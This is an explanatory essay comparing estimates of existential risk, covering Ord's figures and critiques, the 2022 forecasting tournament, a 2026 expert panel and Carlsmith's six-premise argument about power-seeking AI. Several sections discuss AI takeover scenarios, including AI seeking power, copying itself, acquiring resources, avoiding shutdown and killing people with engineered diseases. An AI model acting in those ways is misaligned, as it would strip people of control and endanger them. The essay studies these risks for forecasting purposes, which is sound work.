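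The "other" risks are permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord puts their total at 1 in 50, so at least one of the five must be about 1 in 250 or higher, at least four times his figure for nuclear war. Aird guesses that dystopias and nanotechnology account for most of the total.

Ord includes unforeseen risks because, he argues, scientists asked in 1930 to list the dangers of the next hundred years would have missed most of those in his book. This is a good reason to put the risk above zero, but it doesn't explain why the risk should be 33 times that of nuclear war.

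### Combining the estimates

If the anthropogenic risks are independent, their combined total is

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999) = 17.8%

If the risks in Ord's table are treated as independent, their combined probability is about 1 in 5.6, which Ord rounds to 1 in 6. The natural risks add only 0.01 percentage points. The risks are probably not independent, since a war between great powers could make several of them worse at once, but the total must still lie between 10%, the largest single risk, and 19%, the sum of them all.

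The table also leaves out some of the harm that one danger does by making others worse. Aird's database quotes an interview in which Ord guessed that total existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower if climate change were not an issue, because countries would be under less strain and people now working on the climate could deal with other threats. By that guess, the indirect risk from climate change may be as much as ten times the 1 in 1,000 in the table.

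### The risk if nobody responds

Ord assumed in his figures that humanity would recognise the dangers and make serious efforts to reduce them. If people carried on as usual, he thought the total would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3. Like Sagan, he compared the risk to Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver at present and two under business as usual.

A critic who thinks 1 in 6 is too high may therefore agree with Ord about the dangers but expect people to deal with them better. Someone who thinks Ord exaggerates the dangers could still arrive at 1 in 6 if they expect people to do almost nothing in response.

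Ord expects the danger to pass. According to Aird's database, he gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. That is possible only if the risk later drops to almost nothing, because at a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of survival would fall below one half within four centuries. Sagan also hoped for such a drop after the "time of perils".

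### How much of the gap depends on AI

Ord's total for anthropogenic risk is about 1,700 times his total for natural risk. AI is the largest entry, but removing it only halves the ratio:

| Anthropogenic risks included | Total | Ratio to natural risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 6 | about 1,700 to 1 |
| All except AI | 8.7% | about 870 to 1 |
| All except AI and engineered pandemics | 5.6% | about 560 to 1 |
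| Only nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.3% | about 31 to 1 |

Even without AI, the risk from people in Ord's table is far greater than the risk from nature. But a ratio in the hundreds depends on AI, engineered pandemics and the two miscellaneous entries, which are the dangers with the least evidence. Moving natural pandemics to the natural side would double the natural total and halve the first ratio to about 830 to 1.

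The natural total is uncertain too. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, which covered a similar outcome over the same period, put the risk from supervolcanoes at 0.00003%, as Aird records. Replacing Ord's supervolcano estimate with that figure would make the ratio of human-caused to natural risk about 130,000 to 1. The report also gave lower estimates than Ord for nuclear war (0.005%) and climate change (0.01%).

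### Thorstad on biological risk

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised estimates like Ord's in a long series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks". The early posts deal with climate change, the next few with AI, and later ones with biology.

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) finds no argument in Ord's case that supports the 1 in 30 estimate. (Thorstad describes it as the risk by 2100, whereas Ord's period ends around 2120, but if the risk is steady, correcting for this only lowers it to about 1 in 37.) He argues that although laboratory leaks show that dangerous pathogens escape, they don't show that any of them could end civilisation. A thousand-page study of influenza and similar research for the US government did not mention existential risk, and the deadliest outbreak it modelled killed 80 million people. Thorstad also complains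 that Ord describes the size of the Soviet weapons programme but not its poor results. One expert concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

Ord's main example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Rees also discussed. Thorstad denies that this was its aim. He adds that even if it was, Ord needs to show that such a group could soon have the means to do it.

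Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord accepts that they are unlikely to cause extinction and that most of the risk comes from permanent collapse, but Thorstad says Ord doesn't explain why a collapse would be permanent. Thorstad also doubts that even 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied to the post that other natural pandemics could be far deadlier than COVID-19, so the relevant question is how many of 10,000 different pandemics would kill more than half of the people they infected, and what would happen then.

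Byrnes also pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole century. Amateurs in 2085 may be able to do biological work that a Soviet laboratory could not, and nobody can have direct evidence of that yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted Thorstad's article, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and has advised a European government on biosafety, supported Thorstad. He argued that the Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox and anthrax by the ton because an attacker needs a large system to spread them, so a lone attacker would cause at most a regional incident. His argument is convincing for anthrax, which does not spread between people. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, replied that a contagious disease needs only a small release. The disease might then spread too fast to stop, or infect much of the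 world before anyone noticed symptoms.

The weakest part of Thorstad's case is his claim that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate. One reader counted the support for this claim in an earlier post and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another noted that biology specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%. Their figure is lower than Ord's by about the factor of three that he allows, and it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period.

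Thorstad shows that *The Precipice* does not justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but he doesn't offer a lower number. His conclusion depends on starting from a very low probability and asking Ord for strong evidence to raise it. Someone who starts out unsure whether an engineered pathogen could cause an existential catastrophe would need less evidence.

### An estimate with the steps shown

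Aird's database includes a reply to Ord that does give numbers. James Fodor puts the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2 in a million, by multiplying five probabilities:

- a pathogen that could kill everyone is biologically possible: 1%
- someone could make it within the century: 10%
- someone does make and release it: 20%
- the public health response fails in all major countries: 10%
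- no vaccine or treatment arrives in time: 10%

Fodor estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Readers can see exactly which steps they disagree with, which they can't do with Ord's 1 in 30. But small disagreements multiply, so if every step were three times as likely, the result would be 243 times as high, or about 1 in 2,000. Fodor himself says that nobody should take his estimates very seriously.

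Fodor puts the risk from AI at 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Both give a one in two chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives within the century. They differ only on the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, which is one in five on Ord's figures and one in 1,000 on Fodor's. Fodor reaches one in 1,000 by giving a 10% chance to each of three steps: the AI gains enough power to take over, it has a reason to do so, and it then either kills everyone or keeps control permanently. The 10% for the last step seems low for an AI that has already defeated humanity.

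Putting both of Fodor's estimates into Ord's table lowers the total from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" entries, which have attracted much less criticism than those for AI and pandemics.

### Thorstad on climate change and AI

Thorstad took Ord's estimate for climate change as his first example of exaggeration. The only known direct ways Ord identified for warming to end humanity were runaway and moist greenhouse effects, in which warming feeds on itself until the Earth loses its oceans, and he thought them very unlikely. Much of his 1 in 1,000 must therefore come from mechanisms that nobody has identified. Defenders of the estimate reply that it also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which may be much more likely than extinction. They add that Ord was adjusting a rough starting probability rather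 than modelling scenarios. These replies make the estimate easier to understand but don't provide more support for it.

Thorstad's posts on AI are about a report by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, but the same objection applies to Ord. Almost any agent could achieve more of its goals with more power. Thorstad calls this nearly trivial, since it is true even of a toad, and says it does not follow that the agent would try to take power from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI takeover needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

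If he is right, Ord's one in five should be lower. But Ord never claimed to have proved that capable AI would seek power, and an unproved claim can still have a one in five chance of being true. A gradual handover of power or deliberate misuse could also cause a catastrophe without any AI trying to take over.

### Ord's revisions since 2020

In February 2024, Ord reviewed his four best-known estimates in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far".

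The worst climate scenarios had become less likely for two reasons. Emissions were well below the highest path in scientists' projections, partly because of efforts to reduce them. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. The new range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the danger, whereas the narrower range only showed that the danger had always been smaller than scientists thought.

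On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026. A foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn. His 2020 estimate was low partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. He now expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

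COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments spent less than Ord had hoped on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists developed several vaccines within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord was also encouraged by better air filtration, germ-killing ultraviolet light and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. However, he feared that language models would help people make biological weapons.

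His view of AI had changed in more complicated ways. In 2020 the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which were trained on vast amounts of human writing and were not agents by default. The takeover scenario in his book therefore no longer applied directly. Ord thought the remaining problem was to make AI care about human values rather than teach it what they are. He also thought that such models might level off near human ability without a new approach. He welcomed governments' new interest in AI safety but worried about the race between the largest technology companies.

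Some of the reassuring parts of that account are out of date. Developers have since found new ways to train language models, which now routinely work as agents and outperform human experts on some problems. Ord had allowed for both possibilities. He discussed the talk again in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, but he doesn't seem to have published a new table.

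## The forecasting tournament of 2022 and the expert panel that followed

Ord's table gives one person's judgements, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 put similar questions to 169 people. It rewarded them for good forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%.

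### Who took part and what they forecast

The institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's summary of the AI results swaps the two totals, although its table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.) The superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments. Their track records came mostly from questions that looked ahead two years or less.

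The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute found many of them through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 14 specialists in biological risk, including eight graduate students and one professor. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out during the tournament.

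The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed their answers and wrote a shared account of the best arguments for high and low figures. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The published medians come from the final stage.

A global catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it could leave a few thousand survivors. These questions did not cover a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse that left 5,000 or more people alive, both of which Ord included in his estimates.

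### How to reward a forecast for 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because the forecasts are so hard to score. A forecast for 2024 can be scored once the year is over, but a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction can never be scored.

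For all dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Their score depended on how close those predictions were. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expects the median expert to answer 3% and the median superforecaster 0.4%. Entering 10% as their own forecast doesn't lower their score, because only the 3% and the 0.4% are scored.

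Reciprocal scoring does not penalize unpopular opinions, but it doesn't directly reward correct ones. Its users hope that people who understand the evidence will also be good at predicting how other careful people judge it. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts over many decades.

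Participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. These results give limited reason to prefer the lower figures, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people and high scores may not reflect better judgement. As a group, superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters had discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply have known how their colleagues think.

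### The estimates by cause

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, by Hadshar, Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports most of the medians below. All the medians are for the period up to 2100. For AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, "experts" means specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
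|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | about 0.005% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The last figure for "other natural causes" is the median for experts and superforecasters together, from *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024). It stands in for the experts' own median.

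The figures for pathogens have the weakest support. The tournament's funders worried that written discussion of how a disease could kill everyone might help someone cause it, so the institute asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. The 1% estimate for engineered pathogens is the median answer of the seven biology experts who completed the second survey.

Forecasters also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Grilo calculated the spread of their answers as annual risks. When these are converted to totals for the whole period, 5% of the nonzero answers for extinction from any cause are below about 1 in 100,000, and 5% are above 49%. The highest is about 96%. Five superforecasters answered exactly zero, which Grilo takes to mean "astronomically low". People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, so part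 of the disagreement is probably about how fragile the world is in general.

When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was low.

### Natural and technological risk compared

Adding up medians is crude, but it shows roughly how each group compared the two kinds of risk. Here AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens count as technological:

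| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from technological causes | 0.46% | 4.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.006% | about 0.015% |
| Ratio of technological to natural | 76 to 1 | about 300 to 1 |
| The same ratio without AI | 14 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
| Ratio for global catastrophe | 7 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

If the experts' true median for "other natural causes" were twice the stand-in figure, their ratio for extinction would still be more than 200 to 1. Both groups' ratios are well below Ord's, which is about 830 to 1 when natural pandemics are counted among the natural risks.

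The two groups differed by a factor of ten on technological extinction risk, but only by a factor of two or three on natural risk. We would expect this if the long survival record and the known rates of impacts and eruptions limited guesses about natural risk, while guesses about technology had no such limit.

The ratio is much lower for global catastrophes because of natural pandemics. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity but much less likely to kill everyone.

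Both groups thought natural diseases had become less dangerous. Several teams estimated that, at the historical rate, a pathogen would have a 20–24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The final medians for a natural pathogen were 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among experts. Participants mentioned crowded cities and air travel as reasons for concern, but most gave more weight to vaccines, antibiotics and better health. One team added that many of the worst past epidemics struck populations that had never been exposed to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, such a disaster would require a disease new to everyone.

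Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, but they disagree on how AI and engineered pandemics compare with nuclear war. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered it only five times as dangerous. Ord rates engineered pandemics 33 times as high as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Hadshar's statement that they agree on the ratios between the main dangers, though not on their absolute size, is therefore too broad.

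### Would a catastrophe kill everyone?

Experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as superforecasters did, but they thought nuclear extinction was more than seven times as likely. The experts' median estimates imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' imply one in 54. For engineered pathogens, the shares are one in three for experts and one in 80 for superforecasters. Much of the gap between the groups therefore comes from disagreement about whether anyone would survive a disaster rather than whether one would happen.

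Many participants doubted that a nuclear war could reach everyone, because most of the bombs would probably fall in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. Their answers therefore depended on how severe they expected a nuclear winter to be. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a worldwide nuclear war would. One team pointed out that many researchers who study nuclear winter have campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether the campaigning had influenced the research or resulted from it.

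The pattern for AI is different. Both groups thought that between a sixth and a quarter of AI catastrophes would cause extinction, but the experts thought a catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the other group did. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that people would defend themselves and that an AI would gain little from hunting down remote communities. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, might improve its own abilities until it found a way, and would need to succeed only once. They also thought it could kill people unintentionally by using up resources they need.

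The biology experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, yet their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters, whose extinction estimate was 100 times lower, expected slightly more such attacks. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a disease. The later deadline for the extinction question may also explain part of the mismatch, if the experts expected most of the danger after 2050.

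### Why four months of debate changed few minds

Even the most active participants in the tournament hardly moved towards each other's views, though people would normally move some way towards thoughtful people who disagree with them on the same evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed each argument methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and felt freer to do so because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

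The format may partly explain why participants did not agree more. Those who commented on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges in which feedback could take more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and had forgotten the details by the time anyone replied. The same participant found most other people's notes hasty and felt little connection with a team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another thought the many dropouts had contributed. If these were the main obstacles, smaller groups with more time and live discussion should have agreed more.

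The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, as it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

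This time the question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined to include a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate only partly explained the fall to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

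Since the institute selected people for their disagreement, the 20% and 0.12% do not represent experts and superforecasters in general. The tournament's medians for AI, 3% and 0.38%, are better for that purpose. (In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls the tournament's AI figures as 6% and 1%, but these are its medians for extinction from any cause.)

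Members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Karger accepts that people might agree after 1,000 hours instead of 50 or 100, but sees no evidence for it.

The groups' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

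The sceptics' answers show why the effect is so small. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 20%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if the testers found nothing.

The groups' longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

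That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the thousand-year question covered extinction, the death of half of humanity and a large fall in people's wellbeing. The sceptics' 30% need not include much extinction, but it does show that few of them thought AI was harmless. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The institute also found differences in outlook that had little to do with AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be as dangerous to humans. The two groups were relying on different sets of past cases, which is the reference class problem again, and more facts about AI would not settle which set is the right one.

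### How accurate the forecasters were by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) finds that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule assuming either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

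Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
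| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results stem from the same advances in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result favours the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, the four ratios between the columns could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

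The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected faster technological change of every kind, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

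One argument for the superforecasters' lower risk estimates was their better record. The two groups' similar accuracy on these 38 questions weakens that argument but does not show that the experts' higher estimates are right. For any of the dangers, the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risk by 2100.

A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk depended only partly on their mistaken expectation of slow AI progress. Superforecasters who answered the survey had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they raised the chance to 1%. On the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters would therefore still see less danger than the experts even if they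 accepted the experts' view of how fast AI will advance.

Biology experts have since made a similar mistake about AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological risk, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. The institute concluded that the experts were underestimating what the models could already do.

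More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such questions test views about AI's abilities far better than views about extinction. Experts gave a 3% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2100, and superforecasters 0.38%. If it has not, both forecasts will look reasonable. The result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%.

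### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians assuming either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

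| Cause and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI, with rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any cause, with rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

The 10% and 15% are conditional estimates of the risk of global catastrophe, not extinction. An expert who saw a 30% chance of rapid progress, and otherwise expected slow progress, would put the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If a quarter of AI catastrophes would cause extinction, as the AI experts' medians in 2022 imply, the 10% would include an extinction risk of about 2.5%.

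The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some argued that AI would become so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the remaining dangers substantial. The medians imply a risk of roughly 5% from everything other than AI in both cases, so the experts seem to have expected rapid progress to add a new danger more than to change the old ones.

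Experts and superforecasters agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event involving AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with medians of 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

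Rapid AI progress since 2022 has not obviously made experts more pessimistic about a global catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts put the risk from AI by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress, and the experts as a whole put the risk from any cause at 20%. Both figures are higher than the panel's figures for a world with rapid progress. But the two projects surveyed different groups of experts, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

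### Metaculus

Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave estimates between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Hadshar lists their estimates from about 2023 as a 1.9% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 3.99% chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity. For biological risks, Williams gives a 2021 Metaculus estimate of 0.17% for a disaster that kills more than 95% of people. This also falls between the two groups' estimates, which were for extinction.

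A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that Metaculus had done especially well in the blogger Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and that its estimates for AI were higher than the average superforecaster's. Its success is a modest reason to take the higher figures seriously, but a contest about the coming year is no better a guide to 2100 than the superforecasters' own record. Metaculus also has the problem that reciprocal scoring tries to avoid. Forecasters can receive their scores only if extinction has not happened, so a forecaster who cared only about points would answer as close to zero as the site allows.

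## Estimates for AI by individuals and other groups

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the report that Thorstad criticised, shows every step he took to reach that estimate, whereas survey respondents usually give only a number.

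### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what having power over people would let them do. Carlsmith splits the danger from such systems into six premises, and each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

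| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
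| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubted the second premise mainly because collections of narrow systems might do most of the work. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He thought smaller accidents would probably occur before a trillion-dollar one and serve as a warning, although he was pessimistic about countries cooperating in response. Damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would also be far less severe than the end of human control.

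In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Companies now sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, so the first two premises look more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If both were certain, multiplying his earlier figures for the other premises would give 9.9%. Nearly all the remaining doubt would then be about the third, fourth and fifth premises.

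### Do long chains of premises make the risk look too low?

People rarely give a premise a probability close to 100%, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Six premises at 90% each give a product of 53%, and twelve give 28%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses it along with two related problems.

People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To judge the fifth premise, they should picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. Anyone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a probability.

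A catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound for power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. His estimate also excludes disasters in which people misuse AI that obeys them. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that such a narrow definition can lower an estimate just by moving some of the risk into another category.

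Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with three premises, which gave nearly the same result:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's. But Shah used the same premises, so his result doesn't address the objection to long chains either.

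*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report looks at how humanity might fail, rather than at how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This choice can greatly affect the estimate, because multiplying the probabilities of many required steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. For example, if lasting safety requires success at five separate tasks, each with an 80% chance, the chance of succeeding at all five is 33%, so the risk is 67%.

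Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 1% when he entered low values for the premises and about 40% when he entered high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it.

### Safety leaders, a Harvard audience and language models

Three groups answered similar questions in 2026, and their medians differ widely. The last row gives the AI researchers' answer from 2023 for comparison.

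| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, February | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event, March, before it began | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | None | 40–60% |
| The same people afterwards | The same | None | 60–80% |
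| 241 language models, November | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | None | 5% |

The safety leaders answered before a small summit on existential risk, and their mean estimate was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so their figures also include dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people mostly from one circle of thinkers, who had also been reading one another's memos. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it, so one would expect high estimates from this group.

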